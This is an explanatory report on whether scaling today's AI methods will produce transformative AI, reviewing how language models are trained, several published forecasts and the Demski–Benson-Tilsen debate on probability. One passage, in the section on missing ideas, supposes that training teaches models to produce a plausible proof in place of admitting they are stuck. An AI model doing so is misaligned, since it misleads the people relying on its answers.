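# Whether scaling alone will produce transformative AI, and how to put a probability on it

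## What scaling is, and what transformative AI would be

Scaling means improving AI by applying a known method with more computing power, more data and larger models. Since about 2020 it has been the main way companies have made AI systems more capable. Some forecasters expect larger versions of today's systems, with steady engineering, to become transformative AI, meaning AI that changes civilisation on a large scale, for example by doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Others expect the method to stall before then, and think someone will first have to find a new idea about how machines learn or reason. Estimating the probability that scaling alone will be enough takes some knowledge of how the systems work and of how much the method has already changed while still being called scaling.

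### How developers build a language model

The systems in question are mostly large language models, which produce text (including computer code) one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The model is a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Nearly all current models use the same basic network design, the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017.

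Pretraining sets the parameters. The developer collects a very large body of text, feeds the network a passage, and has it assign a probability to every token that could come next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next. A probability of one half gives a penalty of one bit, and a probability of one eighth gives three bits. Researchers call the average penalty the loss. An algorithm then nudges every parameter in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and moves on to the next passage. The text needs no hand labeling, so a developer can use as much as it can find and afford to process.

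*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens. Most of the text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that the team filtered from 45 terabytes down to 570 gigabytes. Compute is the amount of calculation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter per token, so GPT-3 took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3 × 10²³ FLOP. When a user put ten to a hundred worked examples of a task into the prompt (the text that the model continues), GPT-3 often handled the next case correctly, with no change to its parameters.

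A model that has only been pretrained just continues text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that GPT-3, when asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, returned three more requests for stories. Presumably it was continuing a list of writing exercises. The simplest remedy, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is instruction fine-tuning, in which people write good answers to sample requests and the developer trains the model further on those answers.

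Reinforcement learning from human feedback adds two steps. Ouyang's team at OpenAI had contractors rank several answers to the same request and trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. They then adjusted the language model so that the reward model gave its answers higher scores. Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with this training to those of the full GPT-3, which is over a hundred times larger. For the largest version, this last stage used less than two percent of the compute used in pretraining. But the contractors judged answers to the sort of requests that OpenAI's customers sent, and the new models at first did worse than GPT-3 on several public language tests. Much of the gain probably came from abilities that pretraining had already produced and this training made usable.

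Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the human judge with an automatic check. The model makes many attempts at a mathematics problem with a known answer, or at a program that must pass a set of tests, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This only works if some attempts succeed. In *Will scaling work?*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2023) wrote a debate between an invented Believer and an invented Skeptic. The Believer argued that once a model gets a long proof right one time in a hundred, training can reward that success and raise the rate to ten in a hundred and then ninety. The Skeptic replied that nobody had yet shown that reinforcement learning improves a model's underlying abilities rather than drawing out latent ones. Models from 2024 onwards have substantially weakened that objection for work that a machine can check, though they are weaker evidence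 about other work.

Developers can also use more compute when the model answers. A model does roughly the same amount of calculation for every token, so a longer answer involves more calculation, and later steps can build on earlier ones. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) covers the early form of this, chain-of-thought prompting. Users put examples with intermediate steps into the prompt, or just added "Let's think step by step", and models solved more mathematical and commonsense problems. Newer models write out these steps without prompting because they were trained with rewards for doing so. Developers can let a model write more steps, or run many attempts in parallel and pick the best.

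### What has changed since GPT-3

In this report, a recipe is the full set of methods a developer uses to build a frontier model: the network's design, pretraining, later training and the way the model runs. GPT-3 is about the purest example of enlarging a recipe. Brown and colleagues kept the design of its predecessor, GPT-2, almost unchanged and made the model more than a hundred times larger. In 2022 OpenAI added training on human feedback. The reasoning models of 2024, beginning with OpenAI's o1, combined reinforcement learning on checkable problems with long written reasoning, which gave developers two more ways to use compute. By 2026 the leading systems work as agents that run commands, read the results, correct their mistakes and continue for hours, sometimes alongside many copies of themselves.

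Each of these additions gave developers a new use for compute, and each was also a change of method. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, attributes most of the past decade's efficiency gains to many small changes that add up, and only a minor share to breakthroughs like the transformer. This supports the view that the whole history is one recipe under steady improvement. But efficiency gains only mean reaching the same performance with less compute, and a sceptic can fairly reply that nobody simply built a GPT-3 a thousand times larger with no other changes. On that view, the reasoning models were a new idea that scaling needed. People who disagree about whether scaling worked between 2020 and 2026 or needed new ideas to keep working may be describing the same events.

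### Where the optimism comes from

Much of the case for scaling goes back to two essays. The older is *The Bitter Lesson*, by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019) reviewed seventy years of AI research and found the same pattern in many fields. Researchers built their own understanding of chess, Go or the human vocal tract into their programs. This helped at first and then stopped helping, and a more general method that could use far more computation overtook them. In chess, that method was deep search, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In Go, it was search and self-play, some twenty years later. Sutton's explanation is that researchers plan as though they will always have the same amount of computation, but its price falls exponentially, so they have vastly more of it in little more time than a typical project takes.

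He chose these four or five cases himself, but they are prominent, and they count against the instinct that intelligence must need elaborate design. It is less clear how much they favour today's recipe. In speech recognition, statistical methods from the 1970s beat programs built on phonetics, and deep learning later displaced those statistical methods. The lesson supports betting on general methods that can use more computation, but it doesn't show which one to bet on.

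Sutton does not think the argument of *The Bitter Lesson* favors language models. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with Patel, he granted that language models use massive computation, but said they are also a way of putting in a great deal of human knowledge, in the form of human text. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to supersede them. Patel objected that the two approaches fit together, because pretraining supplies a starting point and developers can then use large amounts of compute for learning from experience, as they had with the models that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is a matter of working out consequences, whereas the physical world has to be learned by acting in it. His position is awkward for anyone who cites *The Bitter Lesson* in support of language models, though he could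 be wrong about where his argument applies.

The second essay, *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, responded to GPT-3 by setting out a strong and a weak version of the hypothesis. In the strong version, once researchers have a design that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and ever more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on varied enough data. In the weak version, which Branwen attributed to DeepMind, compute matters a great deal, but researchers must still find the right algorithms piece by piece.

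Branwen explains why predicting text might lead to something like intelligence by tracing what a model must learn as its prediction error, or loss, falls. A model that guesses at random needs 8 bits per character. Matching the frequencies of letters and spaces brings this down to around 5, and learning spelling and punctuation to 3 or 4. Learning which words tend to occur together brings it below 3. Near 2 bits the sentences start to make sense, and somewhere between 1 and 2 a few of them in a row will sound human. People score about 0.7. The later improvements are tiny and hard to get. Choosing every "he" and "she" correctly saves less than 0.02 bits, and remembering whether a character has died saves far less. To close the remaining gap with people, a model would therefore have to learn causality, common sense and other people's motives.

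Branwen admitted that this argument had always struck him as too much like a magic trick. It establishes what a model with a low enough loss must have learned, but not that any feasible amount of text and compute will get a model there, or that the network won't spend its capacity on memorising ever more facts. He was swayed by GPT-3, which kept to the earlier trend at a size where he had expected the gains to tail off. Brown and colleagues mention other sceptics, who concluded that more hardware and data were not the way forward after doubling model size added only 1.5 percent on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. GPT-3 then scored 76 percent, eight points above the previous record, and 86 percent with examples in the prompt. Some of the test passages were in its training data, though the team judged the effect negligible. Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*,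 Branwen concluded that the hypothesis was holding up.

Branwen's argument still has a gap. By the end of 2023, Patel's Skeptic could claim that models already predicted the next token better than people do, yet nobody thought those models were as capable as people overall. The most likely explanation is that a model can predict better on average because it knows so many facts, while still doing worse on the rare passages that require reasoning. Branwen's argument needs the model to match a person on every passage. He also admitted that he could not tell which abilities a further fall in the loss would bring, and that he knew of nobody who could.

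### AGI and transformative AI

People on both sides of this debate often speak of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Google (2025) described it as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, while Genewein and colleagues compare it with the median person. Their standard is lower than it may sound, since the median person does no scientific research, but they expect the first system that meets it to already be superhuman at many tasks.

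AGI is defined by what a system can do, and transformative AI by its effects on the world. Either could come without the other. AGI might turn out to be what Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call a "normal technology", with effects on the scale of the internet or the smartphone that arrive slowly enough for societies to adapt. Conversely, Genewein and colleagues point out that today's abilities could reshape economies just by becoming cheaper. If the cost of running a fixed workload falls fourfold a year, a job that costs a billion dollars now would cost just under a thousand dollars in ten years. Whether lower costs alone could double the rate of scientific progress is a separate question, and they allow that human work might remain the bottleneck. Patel uses the two terms interchangeably because he assumes that an AI able to automate most cognitive labour would also speed up the research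 that produces better AI.

### The dispute in late 2026

Frontier systems already do some work that only specialists could do a few years ago. Genewein and colleagues' examples include producing a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and finding nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel and drafting repairs. They also mention hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch, many of them formalised in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Some of these runs are very expensive, and success at these tasks does not carry over evenly to other work. Genewein and colleagues regard current models as superhuman in many respects but still not general enough to count as AGI.

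In 2023 Patel gave a 70 percent probability that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would reach AGI by 2040, and a 30 percent probability that his Skeptic was right and language models were a dead end. Many people would now put the first number higher. Others object to any such number because they think the evidence doesn't justify being confidently above 50 percent that scaling will produce transformative AI. Someone can hold this view without predicting that scaling will fail.

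## Stating exactly what is being forecast

A probability that "scaling will be enough" means little until the claim is defined, and people use the phrase for at least three different claims. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field for the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. (Language models wrote most of the draft, and the human researchers directed, checked and revised it.) They describe "arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting" as whether existing architectures, given more compute and data, will reach AGI. But the optimists they describe also expect better training techniques, tools, document retrieval and incremental changes of architecture, and this broader claim is much easier to believe.

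### Three claims under one name

The strictest claim is that pure scaling will produce transformative AI, meaning that developers can get there by enlarging today's recipe without changing it. They may spend more on anything the recipe already includes, such as pretraining, reinforcement learning or longer answers. Branwen's strong hypothesis of 2020 came close to this claim, but it is hard to find anyone who has bet a large budget on it. An opinion piece in Fortune (2025) attributes to virtually the whole generative AI industry the idea that AGI would come "simply by adding more and more data and GPUs" (the chips used for training), and puts the money invested on that premise at around half a trillion dollars. However, the companies that spent the money kept changing their recipes while they spent it. The piece also quotes Nando de Freitas, then a DeepMind researcher, who wrote in May 2022,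 "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" He went straight on to list engineering work that remained, including making the models safer and more efficient.

Direct sufficiency is the claim that scaling plus routine engineering will produce transformative AI without a fundamental advance. Routine engineering includes better data, tuning, tools and efficiency work. Most optimists mean something like this when they say scaling will be enough.

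Under indirect sufficiency, scaling may stall, but only after it has produced AI systems good enough at research to find whatever is missing. Sarma and colleagues describe a group of sceptics who reject this. These sceptics think current architectures can neither reach AGI nor invent the architectures that would, because such invention takes conceptual leaps that current systems can't reliably make. The review's "scaling maximalists" expect AGI from larger versions of current architectures together with AI-assisted research, a view that does not separate the direct claim from the indirect one.

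Pure scaling can't be more probable than direct sufficiency, because if the recipe works unchanged, it also works with some engineering added. If indirect sufficiency counts only when direct sufficiency fails, the probabilities of the two can be added. Suppose someone gives direct sufficiency a 40 percent probability and thinks that, if it fails, there is a one in three chance that scaled systems will find the missing ideas. Indirect sufficiency then adds 20 percentage points, for a total of 60 percent. Asked whether scaling will produce transformative AI, this person could honestly answer 40 percent or 60 percent, depending on whether they include indirect sufficiency.

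People might also find the missing idea themselves. AI could then become transformative quite soon even though scaling alone had failed, so a forecaster can doubt scaling and still expect transformative AI soon. In practice, people and AI systems will probably work on such ideas together, so the forecast needs a rule for when to credit scaling. A reasonable rule is to credit scaling if people would not have found the idea before the deadline without the AI systems' help. Nobody can observe directly whether that is true, but it is the right question to debate.

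### The threshold and the date

The choice of threshold can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues review, AI researchers gave 2047 as the median year for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Full automation also requires companies to deploy the machines, but a gap of 69 years is hard to explain by that alone. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability exists, when organisations deploy it and when society changes as a result. Only the last counts as transformative AI. A forecaster who is 80 percent sure that scaling will produce AGI in a laboratory could reasonably give a much lower probability that it will produce transformative AI.

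The date matters just as much. In his essay, Patel thought it fairly clear that some amount of scaling would produce transformative AI, because a model with the lowest possible prediction error could automate most cognitive labour. Nobody could refute that claim, because it sets no date or budget and a believer can always ask for another tenfold increase in scale. When Patel set a deadline of 2040, he was less confident and put the probability at 70 percent.

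A claim definite enough to forecast might therefore read, "By the end of 2040, AI will have doubled the rate of scientific and technological progress, without any fundamental advance over the methods developers were using in October 2026." Someone would still have to decide how to measure the rate of progress. A worse problem is deciding what counts as a "fundamental advance".

### Where engineering ends and a new idea begins

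A fundamental advance is a new idea about how machines learn or reason that does not follow from scaling up or tuning existing methods. This definition is hard to apply. Sarma and colleagues put "incremental architectural improvements" among the things optimists expect, and "improved architectures" among the things some sceptics think are necessary. If a better architecture arrives in 2029 and works, both camps could say they were right.

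The transformer is a fairly easy case. Before 2017, most language systems used recurrent networks, which read a passage one token at a time and carry a running summary forward. A transformer lets each token draw directly on the tokens before it, and in training it processes a whole passage at once, so developers could use far more compute. Nobody would have arrived at it by enlarging a recurrent network. In Patel's debate, the Skeptic used the step from LSTMs, a recurrent design from the 1990s, to transformers as the yardstick for a large jump. However, translation systems already added attention, the transformer's central mechanism, to recurrent networks, so in 2016 someone could have described the transformer as a simplification of what already existed.

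Mixture-of-experts models clearly count as scaling. The developer splits parts of the network into many smaller networks, called experts, and adds a router that sends each token to only a few of them. This lets the model have many more parameters without doing more calculation per token. The model still learns from the same text in the same way, and a developer with enough money could get much of the benefit by training a larger ordinary model. Patel lists the technique, along with a faster way of computing attention, as a way to save pretraining compute.

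Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is harder to classify. It changed the training procedure only slightly, by replacing the reward model of 2022 with an automatic check, but it greatly changed what models learn from. Models had learned almost entirely from what people wrote or preferred, and now they learned from the results of their own attempts. Patel's two characters would have scored this differently. The Believer expected self-play and fine-tuning on chains of thought to be among the improvements made along the way, so the success of a related method is roughly what the Believer predicted. The Skeptic thought language models were finished unless something of the kind worked, and so would have seen it as the missing piece. Settling the matter would require training a far larger model with only the methods of 2022 to see whether it did as well, and nobody has paid for that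 experiment.

Whether an external memory counts as part of the current approach depends on the kind of memory. Many agents already write notes to a file and read them back into the prompt later, and Sarma and colleagues count retrieval and tool use as part of the current approach. Critics who say that models lack episodic memory, a structured record of their own past, mean something more ambitious, in which the model learns what to keep, how to organise it and when to recall it. Note-taking could gradually improve until it does all of this, in which case there would be no single event to classify.

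The last case is a method that updates a model's weights (its parameters) while it works. Developers generally fix the weights before release, so what a model works out in one session carries over to the next only if someone saves it as text. One remedy would be to retrain the model every night on the day's work, which would need little more than the existing training algorithm. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, describes a model that learns in roughly this way. A much stronger version would let a model absorb an idea from one encounter and apply it wherever it is relevant, without losing other abilities. A child who learns that the sun is at the centre of the solar system, for example, immediately sees the night sky differently. Patel's Skeptic could not see how present training methods would ever achieve this in a model, since each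 example changes the weights only slightly. A method that did so would count as a fundamental advance under almost any rule, while nightly retraining would count as one under very few.

Forecasters should choose their rule in advance, because methods tend to look more routine once they work. They could ask whether the old method would have gained the same ability from a feasible increase in compute, say a hundredfold. This test separates mixture-of-experts from the transformer reasonably well, and researchers can partly run it on small models. A routine improvement tends to save a roughly constant share of compute, whereas a deeper change can make each further increase in compute more useful. The test is less useful for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because the comparison that matters is at full size.

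A cruder approach is to list the methods in use on a given day and the changes that would count as fundamental, such as durable learning from a single experience, and to treat everything else as engineering. Some unexpected development will fit neither category, so it also helps to name a person or panel who will rule on it. However, Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasting platforms such as Metaculus need criteria that anyone can check, so their questions end up being about something narrower, and usually easier to reach, than AGI. A short list of fundamental advances has a similar drawback, because it makes direct sufficiency easier to satisfy.

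The date of the list also matters. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is part of the recipe in October 2026, even if it wasn't in 2023. Someone who starts from today's recipe can therefore give direct sufficiency a higher probability than in 2023 without having changed their mind about anything fundamental. A sceptic can fairly complain that each new idea gets called "scaling" as soon as it works, and the only answer is to say which year's recipe the forecast is about.

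### What the published estimates refer to

The estimate based on the most respondents comes from a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), in which 76 percent thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Taken literally, that phrase describes something close to pure scaling, although some respondents may have assumed that the usual engineering would continue. The wording gives no deadline. It also covers more than language models, but The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, mentions only them.

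The 76 percent is a share of people, though it is easily misread as a probability. A researcher who puts the chance at 5 percent and one who puts it at 35 percent could both tick "unlikely". The survey had 475 respondents, about a fifth of them students. About 67 percent gave a university as their main affiliation and 19 percent a company, and just over half were in North America. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. According to AAAI, about 55 percent took the questions on reasoning and 31 percent those on embodied AI, meaning AI with a physical body. If the share who took the AGI questions was in that range, the 76 percent represents roughly 110 to 200 people, who may have strong opinions on the subject.

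Their answers are also old for this field. The study ran from summer 2024 to spring 2025, so respondents had at most a few months' experience of reasoning models. In the larger surveys, researchers mostly estimate when AI will reach some milestone, not how, so those surveys are little help in checking this result. The AAAI figure is decent evidence that many academics in early 2025 doubted that scaling up the methods they knew would be enough. It is much weaker evidence of what they would think of direct sufficiency from the recipe of late 2026, and no evidence of what they would think of indirect sufficiency.

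Patel's 70 percent has a date, and it is much broader than pure scaling because it also counts "algorithmic progress" and "hardware advances". His examples of algorithmic progress are mostly what others would call engineering, but the phrase could cover an advance of any size, even one as large as the transformer. He also imagined millions of copies of a future model improving the code and training of the next one. His 70 percent is therefore best read as an upper limit on his probability for direct sufficiency. The other 30 percent covered the failure of language models "and anything even roughly in that vein", so there is no obvious place for AGI that arrives in 2045, or for a language model that needed one deep new idea. He was still defending pretraining as a starting point when he interviewed Sutton in 2025.

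Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs the AI Futures Project, gave a number that is easy to misquote. In a September 2025 interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Luisa Rodriguez suggested that some people see the persistent weaknesses of current AI as long-term bottlenecks, whereas he expected that putting more resources into what already works would go a long way. "Probably," he replied, but he gave "maybe a 30% or 40% chance" that the first group was right and that "the current paradigm basically peters out over the next few years". The missing breakthroughs he had in mind were ones such as better data efficiency or online learning, which is learning that continues while a system is in use.

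So the 30 to 40 percent is his probability of a stall, not his probability that scaling suffices or that AGI is far off. The other 60 to 70 percent includes futures where AI systems take over AI research and find new methods before any stall sets in, so it isn't the probability that scaling suffices directly. He also counts fairly modest advances as paradigm shifts. He said shifts of the size needed seem to happen several times a decade, and his examples included the recent training of AI agents to act over long periods, which many forecasters would call engineering.

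This explains how he could be so confident overall. At the time of the interview, his median date for AGI was 2029, and he gave an 80 to 90 percent chance that it would arrive within ten years. Even if AGI were certain to arrive in that time without a stall, his estimates would imply between a one in three and a three in four chance that researchers would overcome a stall within the decade. He may disagree with the sceptics mostly about that chance, which depends more on the speed of research than on the power of scaling.

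Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) give the lowest estimate in *AI Scaling Myths*, where they see "virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI". They reject the view that existing trends in model size, data and training compute will continue for many more orders of magnitude and end in AGI, which is again close to pure scaling. One of their definitions of AGI is also demanding, since it requires AI that can do any economically valuable job as well as any human. They describe the history of AI as a series of steps towards greater generality, with an unknown number still to come, and count instruction-tuned language models as the latest step. By that count, developers had already moved beyond scaling alone when the essay appeared. Instruction tuning is a small addition to pretraining, so if it counts as a step, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards surely does too. The success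 of the reasoning models released later in 2024 therefore does not contradict their claim.

### The disagreement that remains

These estimates range from almost zero to 70 percent, but they are forecasts of different things, so one person could accept nearly all of them. She could think that merely enlarging the recipe of early 2024 would never have produced AGI, and so agree with Narayanan and Kapoor and choose "unlikely" on the AAAI survey. She could also share Kokotajlo's view that the current paradigm will probably not peter out in the next few years, and give a 70 percent probability to AGI by 2040 from scaling and better algorithms together.

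If everyone had to estimate the probability of direct sufficiency for AGI by 2040 from the October 2026 recipe, their estimates would surely differ less, but some disagreement would remain. Narayanan and Kapoor have a reason for doubt that does not depend on how scaling is defined. They lean towards the view that language models mostly learn tasks already represented in their training data, in which case adding data stops helping once all such tasks are included. They allowed that models might improve by generating and checking their own attempts in areas like programming, but expected those areas to be exceptions. Progress since 2024 has made those areas look larger and more valuable than the word "exceptions" suggests, but has not yet shown that models can improve this way in most areas.

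The AAAI survey contains a similar sign of real disagreement. Of those who answered its reasoning questions, 61.8 percent thought at least half of the techniques behind human-level reasoning would need to be symbolic, meaning methods that work with explicit rules and logical statements. "Half" is hard to interpret when a language model writes a program, runs it and reads the result. Still, a researcher who gives that answer expects a different kind of system, and rewording the question about scaling would not make them agree with Patel.

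Sarma and colleagues reach much the same view. They find that definitions explain only some of the disagreement about AGI, since people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still come to very different conclusions. They think the best evidence in the dispute about scaling will be whether models trained with much more compute can handle new kinds of tasks, including ones that require causal reasoning or many dependent steps. Both sides already expect scores on existing benchmarks to keep rising, so higher scores alone should not change either side's view much.

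## Judging the claim that more than fifty percent is unjustified

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a written debate with Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that nobody has the evidence to be confident that AGI is coming soon. Both men have worked on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Both use a more demanding definition of AGI than most surveys do. Benson-Tilsen's earlier essay, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), defines it as something that affects the world on a very large scale the way humanity does, by working out how to work things out. Demski mostly discusses systems that can do almost anything better than people.

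Benson-Tilsen argues that general intelligence probably depends on several ideas about algorithms, which computers don't contain by default. He sees no strong evidence that researchers already have all or most of these ideas. He concludes that people are largely uninformed about how much is missing, and should therefore spread the probability of AGI over many decades. He allows that recent progress should shift some of that probability towards earlier dates, but finds it hard to say how much.

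Demski accepted that general intelligence needs several ideas and that computers lack them by default, but he denied that this makes AGI a long way off. The same reasoning would seem to show that bridges are a long way off, he argued, yet bridges become much more likely once people are trying to build them. Benson-Tilsen agreed that having builders makes a difference, but said that to predict when they will finish the first bridge, you need to know what it takes to build one and how much of that they have already worked out.

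### How large the missing ideas are

Benson-Tilsen expects the missing ideas to be large because human intelligence came from an enormous evolutionary search that selected on whole lives. Evolution can favour a genetic change that subtly improves a mind over twenty years as readily as one that helps within half a second. AI developers get most of their feedback from short tasks and small training runs, so he expects them to find ideas that help quickly and to miss many that don't. His examples of significant ideas include universal computation, probability distributions and gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters during training). Most researchers never have an idea of that size, and extra staff can do little to speed up a series of ideas in which each depends on the last.

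Demski thinks the recent history of AI suggests smaller ideas rather than once-in-a-century insights. Laboratories have changed their training methods twice when scaling was no longer enough, adding human feedback in 2022 and verifiable rewards in 2024. Neither change took a once-in-a-century insight, yet each raised the limit on what models could do. A model that only imitates text can at best do what people can write down in quantity. With human feedback, the limit is what people can recognise as good, and with verifiable rewards it is whatever a machine can check, which can be far beyond human ability. However, Demski noted that these changes had come only about every two years, which would leave time for one or two more before 2030 unless AI systems speed up the research.

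Mateusz Bagiński, who attended an earlier live discussion between the two, compared Demski's position to whack-a-mole. Critics name a weakness and Demski suggests a fix, but Bagiński argued that at some point Demski should expect weaknesses nobody has named. Demski replied that this is a serious problem for safety, where the first missed failure of a very powerful system could be fatal, but not for capability research. Researchers who fail to improve a model can keep trying, so they don't need a general theory of intelligence before they start. Bagiński answered in the comments that the weaknesses might share a hidden cause, which fixing them one at a time would not remove. He also pointed out that the claim in dispute was 60 percent by 2030, and unlimited retries only help with unlimited time.

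Bagiński is right about the date, but Demski's reply is more useful for judging direct sufficiency. If developers can close the remaining gaps with separate fixes, the work is routine engineering, however long it takes. If the gaps have a common cause in the way models learn, removing it would probably take a fundamental advance.

### Whether developers already have the ideas

Benson-Tilsen gave three reasons to doubt that current systems contain most of what is needed: they did badly on truly novel tasks, they needed far more data than people, and a person with the same knowledge could do much more with it. Demski agreed that all three were true of the models of mid-2025. He had found language models excellent as interactive textbooks on category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, but they made basic mistakes when he asked them to apply the material in a slightly new way.

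He doubted that these weaknesses were fundamental. Training rewards models for giving people the answer they asked for, which might teach them to produce a plausible proof instead of admitting that they are stuck. Larger models also generally learn more from the same amount of data, so some of the weaknesses might shrink with size. In the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train models on about as much language as a person encounters, modified transformers reached the level of GPT-2. Benson-Tilsen was unimpressed because GPT-2 is far below current models. Demski noted that he had once thought even this impossible, and that the entrants had small budgets.

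Their deeper disagreement is about what a language model's success at a task shows. Benson-Tilsen thinks that people who watch the models do impressive things have reasonably concluded that the models are surprisingly intelligent, but should also have concluded that the tasks need less general intelligence than they had thought.

An invented example shows how much the missing update can matter. Suppose that in 2015 someone gives a 10 percent chance that a future program will be generally intelligent, and an 80 percent chance that only a generally intelligent program could converse fluently. If conversation doesn't need general intelligence, they think a program without it has an even chance of conversing fluently. The program then converses fluently. Their estimates imply a probability of 0.19 for this, the sum of 0.1 (the program is generally intelligent, and so certain to succeed) and 0.9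 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.09 (it isn't, but succeeds anyway). The chance that the program is generally intelligent rises to 0.10/0.19, or 53 percent, but the chance that conversation needs general intelligence falls from 80 percent to 42 percent.

Suppose the program then fails a test that a generally intelligent program would fail only 20 percent of the time, and any other program 90 percent of the time. The chance that it is generally intelligent drops to 20 percent, and the chance that conversation needs general intelligence drops to 16 percent. Someone who stopped after the conversation would think they had good grounds for a probability above 50 percent. The 20 percent is still twice the starting point, which fits Benson-Tilsen's view that language models should make people expect AGI only somewhat sooner.

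The same calculation can include Demski's explanation of the failures. If poor training would make even a generally intelligent program fail the test 60 percent of the time, the failure is much weaker evidence, and the chance falls only from 53 percent to 43. So the missing update matters most when developers' training choices can't explain a model's failures.

Demski says he too was surprised by how little understanding came with fluent conversation, but he drew a different lesson. If modest ideas were enough for tasks that seemed to need deep ones, modest ideas may also be enough for the remaining tasks. He also worried that people will keep redefining creativity as whatever AI can't yet do. That is a real danger, because people can use the missing update to explain away any success after the fact. But Benson-Tilsen did predict that language models probably wouldn't, within a few years,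 invent many concepts on their own that mathematicians find interesting, do insightful science on their own, or match the models of 2025 with a three-hundredth of the training data. (He later thought a thousandth or less was a better threshold.) The mathematical manuscripts of 2026 are relevant to the first prediction, although a model can prove a new theorem without inventing a new concept.

Someone could accept much of this and still expect fast progress. *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* considers whether models rely mostly on stored knowledge and practised skill, with only slow improvement in their ability to handle unfamiliar problems. Progress would then depend on relevant training data. But the essay gives only about a 20 percent chance that this would seriously slow AI down compared with the median forecasts of Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project. Companies can collect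 or generate data for the kinds of work they care about most, so progress would be faster in those areas than in others.

### What the two men's numbers are about

Benson-Tilsen understood Demski to give about a 50 percent chance of rapidly self-improving general intelligence by 2029, and for much of the debate he argued against 60 percent by 2030. His own estimate was a less than 4 percent chance that the laboratories' current kind of work would lead to AGI by 2030. In the comments he put his probability of AGI by then at about 0.5 to 1 percent.

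By the end of the debate, Demski, the optimist, had lowered his estimate to about 30 percent. He saw two possible routes. One or two more major changes in training might produce AI research assistants capable of major innovation, or scaling alone might get there before the money for larger training runs gives out, around 2028. He thought the second route unlikely, and would not go above 10 percent if nothing changed before July 2030 except a 568-fold increase in training compute.

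Neither man was estimating the probability that scaling is sufficient. A recipe that produces transformative AI in 2038 is sufficient, though it would count as a failure in a debate about 2030. Benson-Tilsen does think humanity still lacks some of the necessary ideas, but in his earlier essay he claimed this "not super strongly". Someone could accept his whole argument about dates and still put the probability of direct sufficiency at about fifty percent.

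Benson-Tilsen's numbers also need more than ignorance to support them. The earlier essay gives AGI a 3 to 10 percent chance in the following 10 to 15 years or so, and another 40 to 45 percent over the 45 years after that, with a median of about 2075. That is roughly half a percent a year at first and one percent a year later. A forecaster who simply spread probability over the century would not make the near years less likely than the later ones. Benson-Tilsen does so because he thinks current AI is missing some ideas. He may well be right, but that is a claim about the technology, and it needs evidence just as Demski's optimism does.

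Demski didn't spread the probability evenly over the years because spending on compute was growing at a rate that could hardly last beyond 2030. If the current approach was going to work, he thought, it was unusually likely to do so before then. Benson-Tilsen found the sharp drop after 2030 hard to understand. If nobody knows whether the recipe needs a slight adjustment or a great deal of work, he said, that uncertainty should make the drop more gradual. Slower growth in compute is still a good reason for the yearly chance to fall after 2030, but it doesn't show how high the chance was before.

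### Why fifty percent is not neutral

The claim that nobody can justify putting more than 50 percent on direct sufficiency is less modest than it sounds. Anyone who gives direct sufficiency at most 50 percent gives at least 50 percent to the alternative, that transformative AI needs a fundamental advance or can't be built at all. If nobody may go above 50 percent without strong evidence, the rule should cover that alternative too, and then everyone without such evidence has to say exactly 50 percent. If the rule covers only scaling, it puts the burden of proof on one side.

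Benson-Tilsen's reason for putting it there is that complicated things don't work unless somebody has found out how to make them work. This is a fair generalisation about technology, but it is less clear how it applies to a technology that already does a great deal, and whose builders often couldn't say in advance which abilities a larger version would have. In any case, it is an argument for a low probability, and people should judge it as one.

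For someone who knows nothing, the starting probability depends on how they divide up the possibilities, so 50 percent isn't the natural place to start. The argument for 50 percent relies on what John Maynard Keynes in 1921 named the principle of indifference, which says that if you have no reason to favour any of several possibilities, you should give them all the same probability. This works well for dice, because the symmetry of a die settles what the possibilities are. Nothing similar settles them for scaling. If the two cases are that scaling is enough and that it isn't, each gets 50 percent. But someone could just as well list four cases, in which the recipe lacks zero, one, two, or three or more fundamental ideas. Scaling is enough only in the first, so its probability drops to 25 percent even though nobody has learned anything about AI.

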